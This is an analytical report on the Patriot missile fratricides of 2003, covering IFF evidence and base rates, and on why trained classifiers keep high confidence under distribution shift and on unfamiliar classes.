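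### Tracks on which crews held fire

The battalion had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. In Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers prepare for an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down an F-18. A battery in Jordan had also found false tracks, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), an Army information paper, confirms that Patriot units did not share information about anomalies across the theatre.

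Crews did hold fire on several bad tracks. About 100 miles south of Echo, Alpha Battery's display changed the other F/A-18's label from unknown target to ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said that Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. The next day, after Echo had lost contact with the command centre, its radar showed fifteen missiles at once. Echo's officers had the authority to fire but no longer trusted the system, so they held fire.

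These episodes are good evidence for the value of holding fire, though they depend on Riggs's unnamed sources. The soldiers had been trying for weeks to tell false missiles from real ones, so they had some practice at discounting suspicious tracks. Riggs's sources said that White's jet appeared as a highly credible missile, unlike any false track they had seen. If so, the scepticism that had worked on doubtful tracks may have failed here because this one looked convincing.

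### Eleven engagements and three incidents

By Hawley's count, US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) were fratricides. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported intercepts in all nine missile engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, judged eight to be successes and the ninth a probable success.

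The Defense Science Board wrote of three fratricide incidents involving Patriot. In one of them, a US F-16 fired at a Patriot battery, so it doesn't count as a Patriot engagement. This happened on 24 March, two days after the Tornado shootdown. The pilot believed that the battery's radar had targeted the aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt no one. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the battery's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the system had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy, which may explain the pilot's belief.

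The 18% figure counts only tracks on which a battery fired, so it is not Patriot's rate of misclassification. Riggs put the number of false missile tracks in the hundreds, and almost all of them ended without a shot, so the software made far more than two errors. The figure also does not show how well holding fire worked in general, because nobody has published how often crews saw a false track and seriously considered shooting at it.

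The Defense Science Board looked for causes beyond the individual crews and identified three shortfalls:

- Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already revealed this, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.
- The combined air defence system lacked situational awareness. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft could not reliably share tracks or match them with one another, so a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".
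- Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software suited the wrong war. The system was largely automatic, as it would need to be under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq it faced a few missiles among a great many friendly aircraft.

The Tornado case fits all three closely. The F/A-18 case best fits the third, because automatic mode turned an order to get ready into a launch. IFF's role in that case is unclear because no published finding establishes whether White's transponder answered. If interference had created a separate, false missile track near the jet, a correct reply might have identified White as a friend but left the false track on the screen.

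According to Government Executive, an Army lessons briefing had reached similar conclusions in 2003. The briefing rated electronic identification as unreliable, recommended manual operation and urged commanders to avoid leaving fire units on their own. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. By December 2004 the Army was adding satellite radio links to battalion command centres and improving the software that classifies and matches tracks.

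### Would a confidence threshold have stopped the shots?

In 2003, Patriot applied programmed criteria, not a trained network. No published investigation mentions that the display showed crews a confidence score for a missile label, or any other indication of doubt about it. Patriot did have some coarse grades for identity, including "unknown", "assumed friend" and "true friend", but these concern whose an object is, and there is no sign of an equivalent for what it is, such as "assumed missile". The phrase "highly credible" in Riggs's story seems to describe how the track looked to soldiers, not a rating from the computer. The secret reports may contain more information.

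Based on public evidence, a confidence threshold could not have stopped either shot, because the crews had no confidence score to compare with it. It is more useful to ask whether a score would have been low if engineers had added one.

For the Tornado, the score could have been high or low, depending on what it measured. A score for how closely the track fitted the criteria might have been high, since the criteria were so broad that the aircraft could have been well inside them. The RAF board's summary gives no measurements that would settle this. The broken transponder would have raised a score that treated IFF silence as evidence of a missile. But a score for how stable the label was might have been low, because the pilot had only just begun to descend and the board expected the label to change as the descent continued. A rule that required the label to persist for longer could therefore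 have saved the Tornado, if the Patriot crew could have waited for part of the minute they had.

A threshold looks less promising for the F/A-18. Two batteries reported the same missile, and the track had a plausible launch point and an impact point on a Patriot position. Each of these would probably have raised any reasonable confidence score. The system may have held contrary evidence in a tab called track amplification data, which would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The interceptors launched before Echo's crew could check it. If the recorded speed was an aircraft's, a score that included speed should have been low. But if interference had corrupted the track, the speed might also have looked like a missile's, and checking it would only have made the crew more confident.

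Writers on military AI often use these cases. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* opens with the Tornado, and the AI Incident Database, an online catalogue, files The Washington Post's story under an AI incident. The cases support some claims that matter for trained classifiers. A fielded weapon can show its crew a wrong label without any sign of uncertainty, people will act on that label, and even a hold on every shot can fail when the people who lift it rely on the label. The cases also show software operating in conditions its designers had not prepared it for, which is a loose form of distribution shift.

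The two shootdowns are not evidence about how trained networks assign confidence. Patriot misclassified the Tornado because people had drawn the criteria too widely, and engineers could respond by narrowing them. A network learns its own boundaries from examples, and its errors on unfamiliar aircraft may have quite different causes. It also attaches a confidence score to every label, which Patriot apparently did not, so an abstention rule could at least use that score. Experiments on networks are needed to show whether the score falls when an aircraft is unlike the training examples.

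## Missing replies and rare enemies

Even without a neural network, a weapon can label a target confidently on little evidence. A fixed rule can do this by treating missing evidence as a sign of an enemy. A sound probability calculation can do it too, if it assumes that enemies are much more common than they are. An abstention rule would let these labels through because their confidence is high.

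### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds:

$$\text{odds of an enemy after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{enemy})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{friend})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence is as likely from a friend as from an enemy, and the odds should not change.

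A missile never answers an IFF query, so the likelihood ratio for a silent track is 1 divided by the share of friendly aircraft that also fail to answer. If 1% of friendly aircraft are silent, the ratio is 100, and if 40% are silent, it is only 2.5. How strongly silence points to a missile therefore depends on how often friendly equipment fails. A rule that simply lists "no IFF reply" among the marks of a missile does not account for that rate, so it gives silence the same weight whether every transponder works or half of them are broken.

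Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, works through an example for the Pentagon's missile defence planners. In the example's invented figures, 90% of hostile aircraft and 40% of friendly ones do not reply, a ratio of 2.25. If one aircraft in ten is hostile, a missing reply raises the chance that an aircraft is hostile from 10% to 20%, which is a reason to look more closely but not to shoot.

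Sometimes silence is worth nothing at all. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no Mode 1 codes, so it couldn't have got a valid Mode 1 reply from anyone. When every aircraft is silent, the ratio is exactly 1. Software that stores "no valid reply" without recording whether the battery was able to ask can't tell this case from a real refusal to answer. (The published findings don't explain how Patriot handled the missing mode.)

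A system can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 1% of friends fail to answer in each of two IFF modes. If the failures were independent, silence in both modes would have a ratio of 10,000. But a dead power supply, the most likely cause of the Tornado's silence, could stop both replies. If every failure affects both modes, the second silence adds no evidence and the ratio is still 100.

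*Avoiding Fratricide*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, distinguished "not shown to be friendly" from "shown to be hostile" ten years before the Tornado was lost. The rules of engagement determine how to treat an aircraft that has not been shown to be either. Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier assumed that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could prove otherwise, because one attacker getting through could disable the ship. Fighters defending a large area, with more layers of defence behind them, assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had evidence against it.

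The carrier rule may be a reasonable policy for what to do when a track's identity is unknown. But if the software applies the rule and then displays "hostile", the crew can't see whether the label came from evidence or from the rule's assumption. Moving a silent track straight to "hostile" skips "unknown" and "suspect", the labels that would have shown the doubt.

Friendly aircraft also fail to reply when their pilots have switched off IFF on purpose. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* reports that several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment they had done this in Vietnam on entering enemy airspace, for fear that a query would make the transponder give away their position. To find accidental failures earlier, the RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off,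 and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the system could fail, according to the Ministry of Defence. If fewer friendly aircraft failed to reply, a missing reply would also be better evidence of an enemy.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

When enemies are rare, a track can be unlikely to be an enemy even if good evidence suggests it is one. The "odds before" in Bayes' rule come from the base rate, which is how common each class is before anyone looks at a particular track. In Iraq in 2003, the odds of an enemy were very low. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days. It rounded this to 4,000 friends per enemy, though the figures give nearly 4,600.

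Suppose that a track shows something 100 times likelier from a missile than from a friend, such as IFF silence when 1% of friends are silent. The odds of a missile become

$$\frac{9}{41{,}000} \times 100 \approx 0.022,$$

which is a probability of about 2%. Counting aircraft gives the same answer. All nine missiles would be silent, but so would 410 friendly flights, and nine out of 419 is about 2%. To be 95% sure of a missile, a crew needs odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to be about 87,000 times likelier from a missile than from a friend.

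| Enemies to friends | Chance of an enemy, given evidence with a ratio of 100 | Ratio needed for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99% | 19 |
| 1 to 9 | 92% | 171 |
| 1 to 99 | 50% | 1,881 |
| 23 to 41,000 | 5% | 34,000 |
| 9 to 41,000 | 2% | 87,000 |

Better transponders would have helped, but perhaps less than one might expect. *Discussion of Cause Failure Rates and Conditioning Factors*, a British analysis of collision risk, counted 13 IFF faults in 34,096 Tornado flying hours between December 2011 and September 2013, or one in about 2,600 hours. Those aircraft carried a later IFF set than the one used in 2003. If each of the 41,000 sorties had lasted an hour and had the same fault rate, about 16 friendly aircraft would have failed to reply, compared with nine missiles. A track that did not reply would then have been a missile only about 36% of the time. The estimate leaves out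 pilots who switched IFF off and ground crews who loaded the wrong key.

These sums are only a rough guide to what a Patriot crew faced, because they count sorties rather than tracks. One flight might appear on several batteries' screens and never come near the others. The Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft by the 60 deployed batteries in the millions, so even a very rare error had many chances to happen.

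The nine is uncertain for a different reason, because it counts engagements rather than launches. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a US Central Command spokesperson as saying that Patriot units did not engage six more Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information found 23 launches in an Army report, according to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003). Using 23 instead of nine raises the 2% to about 5%, which is still far too low to justify a shot.

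All nine were also ballistic missiles, whereas the system had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions no attack by a real anti-radiation missile, so the base rate for that label may have been lower still. An average over 30 days is also a poor guide to the odds at a particular minute, because a warning that Iraq has just launched a missile should raise them sharply for a while. The 2003 ratio doesn't apply to other wars either. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that the US F-16 lost on 4 December 2026 to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft went down after several Iranian drone and missile threats.

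The record suggests that the evidence behind Patriot's shots was far better than 100 to 1. Patriot units fired at all nine missiles and at two of about 41,000 friendly flights, so a missile was roughly 20,500 times likelier than a friendly flight to draw a shot. That ratio is so high partly because crews held fire and partly because many flights never came near a battery. Yet two of the 11 engagements were against friends. If enemies had been as common as friends, the same ratio would have meant about one wrong engagement in 20,000.

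### Why a balanced test reports 99%

Testers need plenty of examples of each class, so they may well use equal numbers of friends and enemies. Suppose they run 1,000 missile tracks and 1,000 friendly tracks through a classifier, and a pattern of speed and altitude appears in 500 of the missile tracks and five of the friendly ones. The classifier learns to report a 99% chance of a missile for that pattern. This is correct for the test, where 500 of the 505 tracks with the pattern are missiles.

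In Iraq the same pattern would appear in half of the nine missiles and in about 205 of the 41,000 friendly flights. An object showing the pattern would have about a 2% chance of being a missile, but the classifier would still report 99%. An abstention rule with a threshold of 0.95 would accept all of these labels.

Machine learning researchers call this label shift. The mix of classes changes, while the tracks within each class look the same as before. It is an unusual kind of distribution shift because the aircraft needn't look unfamiliar. The classifier can have learned exactly what missiles and friendly aircraft look like and still have the wrong estimate of how often each will appear.

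If engineers know both mixes, the correction is simple. They multiply the odds the classifier reports by the enemy-to-friend ratio in use, and divide by the ratio in the test:

$$\text{corrected odds} = \text{reported odds} \times \frac{\text{ratio in use}}{\text{ratio in the test}}$$

Here the reported odds are 100 to 1 and the test ratio is 1, so the corrected probability is again 2%. With two labels, the correction changes how strong the evidence must be before the system may answer, but tracks keep the same ranking by missile probability. To reach 0.95 after the correction, a track needs an original score of about 0.99999.

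Few tests are large enough to show that such a score deserves trust. If 1,000 friendly tracks produce no score that high, the true rate among friends could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 87,000, testers would need about 260,000 friendly tracks with no such score, and those tracks would have to resemble the ones in the war.

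The base rate is just as hard to estimate. Ralston expects intelligence staff to do so before combat, and notes that the share of friends could reach 99% after several days of a successful air campaign. If planners assume one enemy for every nine friends but the real figure is one for every 99, evidence with a ratio of 100 would yield a reported probability of 92% when the true probability is about 50%. Underestimating the share of enemies is dangerous too. In a raid where enemies were as common as friends, a system set for the average of the 2003 war would report 2% for the same evidence, when the true probability was 99%.

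Crews make their own estimates of how likely an aircraft is to be hostile, often without meaning to. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, analysis of training exercises showed that an air defence unit that had just been attacked was much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. That can be sensible when attacks come in waves, but it also means crews are most suspicious just after a raid, when a friendly jet may be flying home.

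Using the correct base rate can rule out shooting altogether. Ralston's example combines IFF with visual sighting, radar recognition of aircraft types and reports over a data network. If all four sources indicate an enemy and their errors are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 270. If one aircraft in ten is hostile, the probability of an enemy is then 97%, and the rule with the lowest expected penalty declares the aircraft hostile. If only one in 100 is hostile, the probability falls to 73%. Because Ralston assigns a high penalty to shooting a friend, the best rule in that case never declares any aircraft hostile.

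Patriot followed much the same rule towards aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* describes its batteries as being on permanent weapons hold against aircraft. No ground unit shot down a friendly aircraft, even though many strayed into Army air defence areas. Patriot also played essentially no part in defending against enemy aircraft.

### Fewer frames, similar confidence

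Trained models may have a related problem if their confidence doesn't fall when evidence goes missing. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that takes images and text. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from 15 to 18 frames of each video and then from six. It had to give a confidence score between 0 and 1, and its instructions allowed it to abstain if the frames weren't enough.

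| | 15 to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Error rate, all answers | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage with a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate among answers above the threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

The median confidence was 0.9 both times. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not indicate when its classifications are unreliable, because it barely changed after about two thirds of the frames were lost.

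That conclusion seems too strong for these figures. Confidence should follow the chance of being right, not the number of frames, and six frames were still enough to answer many of the questions. Errors rose by about four percentage points while confidence fell by about three, which is a fairly close match. The abstention rule also worked, since the model answered fewer questions and the error rate above the threshold stayed at about 9%. In Ortiz's example of overconfidence, a question about two dogs, the model gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70, which the 0.71 threshold would have rejected.

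Other results in the same experiment are more worrying. Ortiz also measured confidence by the probability the model gave to its chosen answer letter. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy on this version of the task fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the mean probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861, so the model's overconfidence grew from about five points to about nine. The 9% was also steady only overall, not for every type of question. On questions about who, what or where, the model gave 81 answers above the threshold in each condition, and the number of wrong ones rose from six to 11. The rule let those extra errors through, though five answers are too few to prove much.

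The experiment covers one older model and one set of everyday videos, so its results can't be used to estimate the error rate of a radar system. Ortiz also removed frames on a fixed schedule, whatever the right answer was, whereas an IFF reply is more likely to be missing if the track is an enemy. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model would treat a missing reply as stronger evidence of an enemy than it is. It does give some reason to doubt that a confidence score shows how much evidence the model had.

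Ortiz recommends monitoring the inputs directly, for example by counting frames, instead of waiting for confidence to drop. A battery could similarly check whether its codes are loaded and its data link is working. It could also track how many known friendly aircraft are answering its queries, which would help the crew estimate how often friendly aircraft fail to reply, a number that a fixed rule about silence leaves out.

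## Why trained classifiers stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

A trained network's confidence score can help prevent errors on aircraft unlike its training examples only if the score drops for those aircraft. In many networks it barely drops, partly because of how they calculate it.

### How softmax produces a confidence score

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label it can give. Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. If $z_k$ is the raw score for label $k$, the confidence in that label is

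$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network classifies objects as "anti-radiation missile", "ballistic missile" or "aeroplane", and one object gets raw scores of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 148, 7.4 and 2.7, so the confidence in "anti-radiation missile" is 148 out of 158.5, or 94%. A second object, of a type missing from the training data, gets −5, −8 and −9. The confidence is still 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Subtracting 10 from every score divides every exponential by the same number, which cancels out in the fraction.

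A network's confidences have to add up to one, so it must divide them among the labels it knows. A 94% confidence in "missile" therefore means that this label fit much better than the others, not that the object is much like a missile. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft variant that the network has no label for but that looks like a C-47, a military transport. If "C-47" fits much better than the other labels, it gets almost all of the total.

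Training also makes the margins wide. Engineers usually train a classifier with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its confidence in the correct label. This penalty keeps shrinking as confidence rises from 99% to 99.9%, so training continues to widen the margins even after the network gets every example right. Since every training example belongs to one of the network's classes, ordinary training never rewards the network for spreading its confidence evenly across those classes when an object belongs to none of them.

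### Why confidence can rise with distance

Confidence can even increase as an input becomes less familiar. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved this in 2019 for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

1. Once it is fixed which ReLUs pass their number on and which output zero, the rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. The raw scores are then a linear function of the input.
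2. A network has a finite number of ReLUs, so it has a finite number of these on-off patterns. Each pattern applies in a region with flat sides and no dents, which a straight line can enter only once.
3. A straight line that runs outwards for ever must therefore end up in one region and stay there.
4. In that last region, each raw score changes at a constant rate with distance. Unless the two leading scores rise at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1.

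If no two labels have identical weights in the region, exact ties are so rare that the result holds for almost every direction.

With two labels, confidence depends only on the gap between the raw scores. Suppose the gap is zero at the boundary between the labels and grows by 2 for each unit of distance $d$. The confidence is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2d}}$$

| Distance from the boundary | Gap between raw scores | Confidence |
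|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% |

A threshold of 0.99 would reject inputs within about 2.3 units of the boundary and accept everything farther away. If all the training examples lay within three units of the boundary, an input five units away would be unlike any of them but would still get a higher score than all of them.

The theorem doesn't specify how far an input must be from the training data to get a high score. Inputs from a real aircraft may never be that far away, because pixels have a maximum brightness and engineers usually rescale measurements before the network receives them. The proof also doesn't cover components that aren't piecewise linear, such as the attention layers in many newer models. So it shows that no threshold below 1 is safe against every possible input to a ReLU network, but not that the unfamiliar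 aircraft a battery is likely to meet will get high scores. *Open-Set Recognition of Human Activities from Head-Mounted Inertial Sensor* also notes that softmax can be overconfident far from the training data.

A classifier can misidentify aircraft that are close to its training data as well as those that are far from it. Chen and colleagues' C-47 lookalike is misclassified because it resembles a known type. Softmax can give high confidence in both cases, and only experiments can show how often it does.

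### Familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues drew attention to overconfidence by showing that modern networks were worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier. Temperature scaling largely fixed this on data similar to the training data. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed that the fix often failed even under moderate distribution shift. Ensembles performed best under shift among the methods they compared.

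Abstention depends more on ranking than on calibration. Rabanser and Papernot tested whether a network's ranking survives a shift, using three sets of data:

- "Two moons" is an artificial set of points in two interlocking crescents. They sheared, rotated or moved the crescents after training.
- CIFAR-10C consists of small photographs in ten classes, with noise, blur and other corruptions in five grades of severity.
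- Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images for detecting cancer. The test images came from a different hospital system than the training images.

All three shifts widened the selective classification gap, and more severe shifts widened it further. For example, if the crescents rotate while the network's boundary stays where it was, some points from one class land well inside the other's region, where confidence is high. Rabanser and Papernot also derived an upper limit on the extra gap, based on how much the new data differ from the training data. Because this is only an upper limit, a large shift makes a bad ranking possible but not certain.

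In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on satellite and aerial images. They took 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and kept their weights fixed. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was a simple baseline with no learning. The team trained a single layer on top of each encoder to classify images in four datasets, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

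Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under grade 3 cloud and 15% under grade 5. Grade 3 sensor noise alone reduced it to 15%. Almost every encoder became overconfident, and more so as corruption increased.

Lehmann and colleagues then rejected the 10% of images with the lowest confidence and measured how much accuracy improved on the rest. The average gain fell towards zero as the corruption grew. It went slightly below zero for the baseline under cloud and for three of the satellite encoders under sensor noise, so rejecting images made those networks less accurate.

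Some of that decline follows from the error rate alone. If 85% of labels are wrong, rejecting a tenth of the images can't help much, even if every rejected image is an error. The area between the risk-coverage curve and the curve for a perfect ranking measures the ranking itself better. It is zero for a perfect ranking and about $-a \ln a$ for a random one, where $a$ is the accuracy. The last two columns below are rough calculations from the average accuracies.

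| Images | Average accuracy | Measured shortfall in ranking | Shortfall if ranking were random | Largest possible gain from rejecting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.15 | 9.3 points |
| Motion blur, grade 5 | 47% | 0.148 | 0.35 | 5.2 points |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.37 | 3.8 points |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.28 | 1.7 points |

On clean images, ranking by confidence score was about three quarters of the way from random to perfect. Under grade 3 cloud it was about half of the way, and under grade 5 about 30%. The scores were much less informative under cloud but still carried some information, so these networks fall between the trial and the 1,000-track example, where the scores were uninformative. The rule failed mainly because errors increased far beyond what a 10% rejection could remove, while the ranking also got worse.

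A weapon with a fixed confidence threshold could reject more than 10% of its inputs if their scores fell far enough, but many scores did not. On average, 9.9% of the test images received a wrong label with confidence above 0.9, counting only images whose internal representation had moved more than the median amount under corruption. The full share of such errors is therefore at least 9.9%, so a threshold of 0.9 would have let through wrong labels for at least about one in ten images.

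Temperature scaling didn't help. The team fitted it on 400 clean images, as an engineer would have to do before a war, and then tested it under grade 3 cloud. The satellite encoders' calibration error went from 0.400 to 0.403. If the scores are overconfident, an error of 0.4 could mean an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 35%.

On clean satellite images, encoders trained on satellite images did about as well as encoders trained on photographs, but under corruption the satellite encoders had the larger calibration error in all 15 combinations of corruption and grade. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' internal representations change too little when an image degrades, so the final layer gets little information about the degradation. On a scale where 1 means the overall arrangement of the representations did not change, the satellite encoders scored about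 0.82 under corruption and the photograph encoders about 0.61. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. The groups also differ in size and design, and the representations of one satellite encoder, Panopticon, changed little even though it was the least overconfident of all.

Clean tests did not identify the best-calibrated encoder under cloud, which may be the most awkward result for anyone buying such a system. The correlation between the encoders' rankings in clean tests and under cloud was 0.07 at grade 3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

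Studies of radar targets have found similar drops in accuracy. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, including US Navy and Air Force researchers, trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. They averaged 94% accuracy on simulated images and 79% on real ones, though the team had used some of the real images to tune the training. On 114 real images taken from a steeper angle, the average was 54%, and individual networks ranged from 11% to 96%. One network's good test result is therefore weak evidence that another trained in the same way will do well. The study measured accuracy rather than confidence, so it shows that errors increase on unfamiliar images but not whether a confidence threshold would catch them.

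High overall accuracy can also hide complete failure on some classes. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) trained ship classifiers on radar images from one satellite and tested them on those from another. One classifier was 64.5% accurate, but only because about 64.5% of the ships were cargo ships. It recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing vessels.

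### Objects missing from the training data

A battery may also meet aircraft that its network has no label for. Researchers simulate this by leaving some classes out of training and then checking whether objects from those classes get lower confidence. The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar object gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A value of 100% means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 50% is no better than chance. Below 50%, unfamiliar objects tend to get the higher scores.

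Using radar images from two satellites, Awais and colleagues left out cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels in turn and tested six pretrained models each time. In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) used infrared images of vehicles from a US Army dataset. They trained a network on tracked vehicles, such as tanks, and tested it on wheeled ones, then did the reverse. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 50 aircraft variants and tested it on 50 others. *Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering* tested a security system that recognises activities from signals in an optical fibre.

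| Sensor | Classes missing from training | AUROC of the confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite radar, 1.5 m resolution | Cargo ships | 63% |
| Satellite radar, 1.5 m resolution | Fishing vessels | 42% |
| Satellite radar, 1.5 m resolution | Tankers | 43% |
| Satellite radar, 20 m resolution | Cargo ships | 46% |
| Satellite radar, 20 m resolution | Fishing vessels | 75% |
| Satellite radar, 20 m resolution | Tankers | 58% |
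| Infrared camera | Wheeled vehicles | 53% |
| Infrared camera | Tracked vehicles | 80% |
| Photographs | 50 aircraft variants | 65% |
| Optical fibre | Activities such as climbing | 75% |

*The ship figures are for the best of the six models in each test.*

The results vary widely, even for the same sensor. In half of the ship tests, confidence was misleading for all six models, with even the best scoring below 50%. One model correctly classified 97.7% of the cargo ships and tankers in the sharper images, yet its confidence was generally higher for fishing vessels, which were missing from its training data. A buyer could not have predicted this from the model's high accuracy on familiar ships.

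In the infrared tests, how much confidence fell on unfamiliar vehicles depended on which types the designers left out of training. A network trained on wheeled vehicles gave noticeably lower confidence scores to tracked ones, but a network trained on tracked vehicles gave similar scores to both groups, even though the wheeled group included civilian pickups and SUVs.

AUROC describes the ranking over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many errors would pass a particular one. In Chen and colleagues' aircraft test, the threshold accepted 31% of the unfamiliar aircraft as known types while rejecting 48% of the familiar ones. It also accepted 87% of the unfamiliar aircraft that had a confidence of at least 0.9. The 31% and 87% figures imply that about 36% of all unfamiliar aircraft scored 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold reduced the share accepted to 12%, but the system then rejected 70%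 of the aircraft it was supposed to recognise, which a crew might tolerate on a quiet day but probably not during a raid.

Chen and colleagues argue that a better encoder can make the problem worse, because the 87% had been 48% with an older, weaker one. The comparison is limited because both percentages count only the unfamiliar aircraft that scored at least 0.9, and the size of that group can change with the encoder. If fewer unfamiliar aircraft scored that high with the better encoder, it could have made fewer confident errors overall despite the higher percentage.

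*An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* reports even higher rates of confident error for a network that recognised hand gestures from WiFi signals. The researchers trained it on five gestures and tested it on a sixth, leaving out a different gesture in each of six runs. The network mislabelled between 50% and 74% of the samples of the missing gesture with a confidence above 0.8. Its average confidence was 0.90 to 0.91 for familiar gestures and 0.76 to 0.83 for the missing one.

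The optical fibre system classified 99.9% of familiar activities correctly, with an average confidence of 0.975. When someone climbed, an activity missing from its training data, it nearly always classified this as "walking", with an average confidence of 0.976. Any confidence threshold that rejected a large share of these errors would also reject a large share of correct answers. The WiFi and fibre systems both measure reflected or disturbed signals, so their errors show that the problem isn't confined to photographs, although WiFi gestures and fibre alarms are not military targets.

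### Where confidence does fall

Some results are more encouraging. Under moderate motion blur, 13 of the 16 encoders Lehmann and colleagues tested had a calibration error below 0.2, and ViT-L/16, a large vision model, had an error of only 0.04. Under grade 3 cloud, a small model, Swin-Tiny, had an error of 0.09, while all the others exceeded 0.2. Swin-Tiny had no such advantage under motion blur, so the choice of a robust model may depend on the type of corruption the buyer expects.

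Stronger classifiers may also be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Sagar Vaze and colleagues argued this in 2022 after finding that the confidence scores of networks with higher accuracy on familiar classes also better separated those classes from unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues' tests with a modern encoder partly support this. Confidence reached an AUROC of 85% on birds and on a large collection of everyday objects, compared with 65% on aircraft. Aircraft variants can be nearly identical, which may explain the difference.

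In tests on ship images, Awais and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on familiar ships did not predict how well it detected unfamiliar ones. Their classifiers were most accurate when trained on the sharper images with cargo ships left out, but they then detected cargo ships poorly by every measure the team tried.

Ensembles have a mixed record too. They reduced the ranking gap in Rabanser and Papernot's calibration experiments, but those involved no shift. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests under cloud, ensembles of five final layers reduced calibration error somewhat at grade 3, but the remaining error was large. For one encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered the error by 0.026 at grade 3 and raised it by 0.027 at grade 5. All five members shared one fixed encoder, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. Five networks trained separately from the start might give different answers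 more often on a strange input, which would lower their average confidence further.

The best result on aircraft comes from *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), which used radar range profiles. These record how strongly each part of an aircraft reflects radar along the line of sight. The study trained a network on nine simulated aircraft types and tested it on three others, with noise and jamming added to the signals. The network reached an AUROC of 90.5% while accepting 99.75% of the familiar aircraft. It relied on an extra step called OpenMax, which adjusts the scores according to how far an object lies from the typical members of each class, so the result isn't evidence for ordinary softmax. The study held out only one set of three types, and the ship results suggest that another set could have given a quite different figure. Even a good AUROC doesn't show how many unfamiliar aircraft get past a threshold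 loose enough to accept nearly all the familiar ones.

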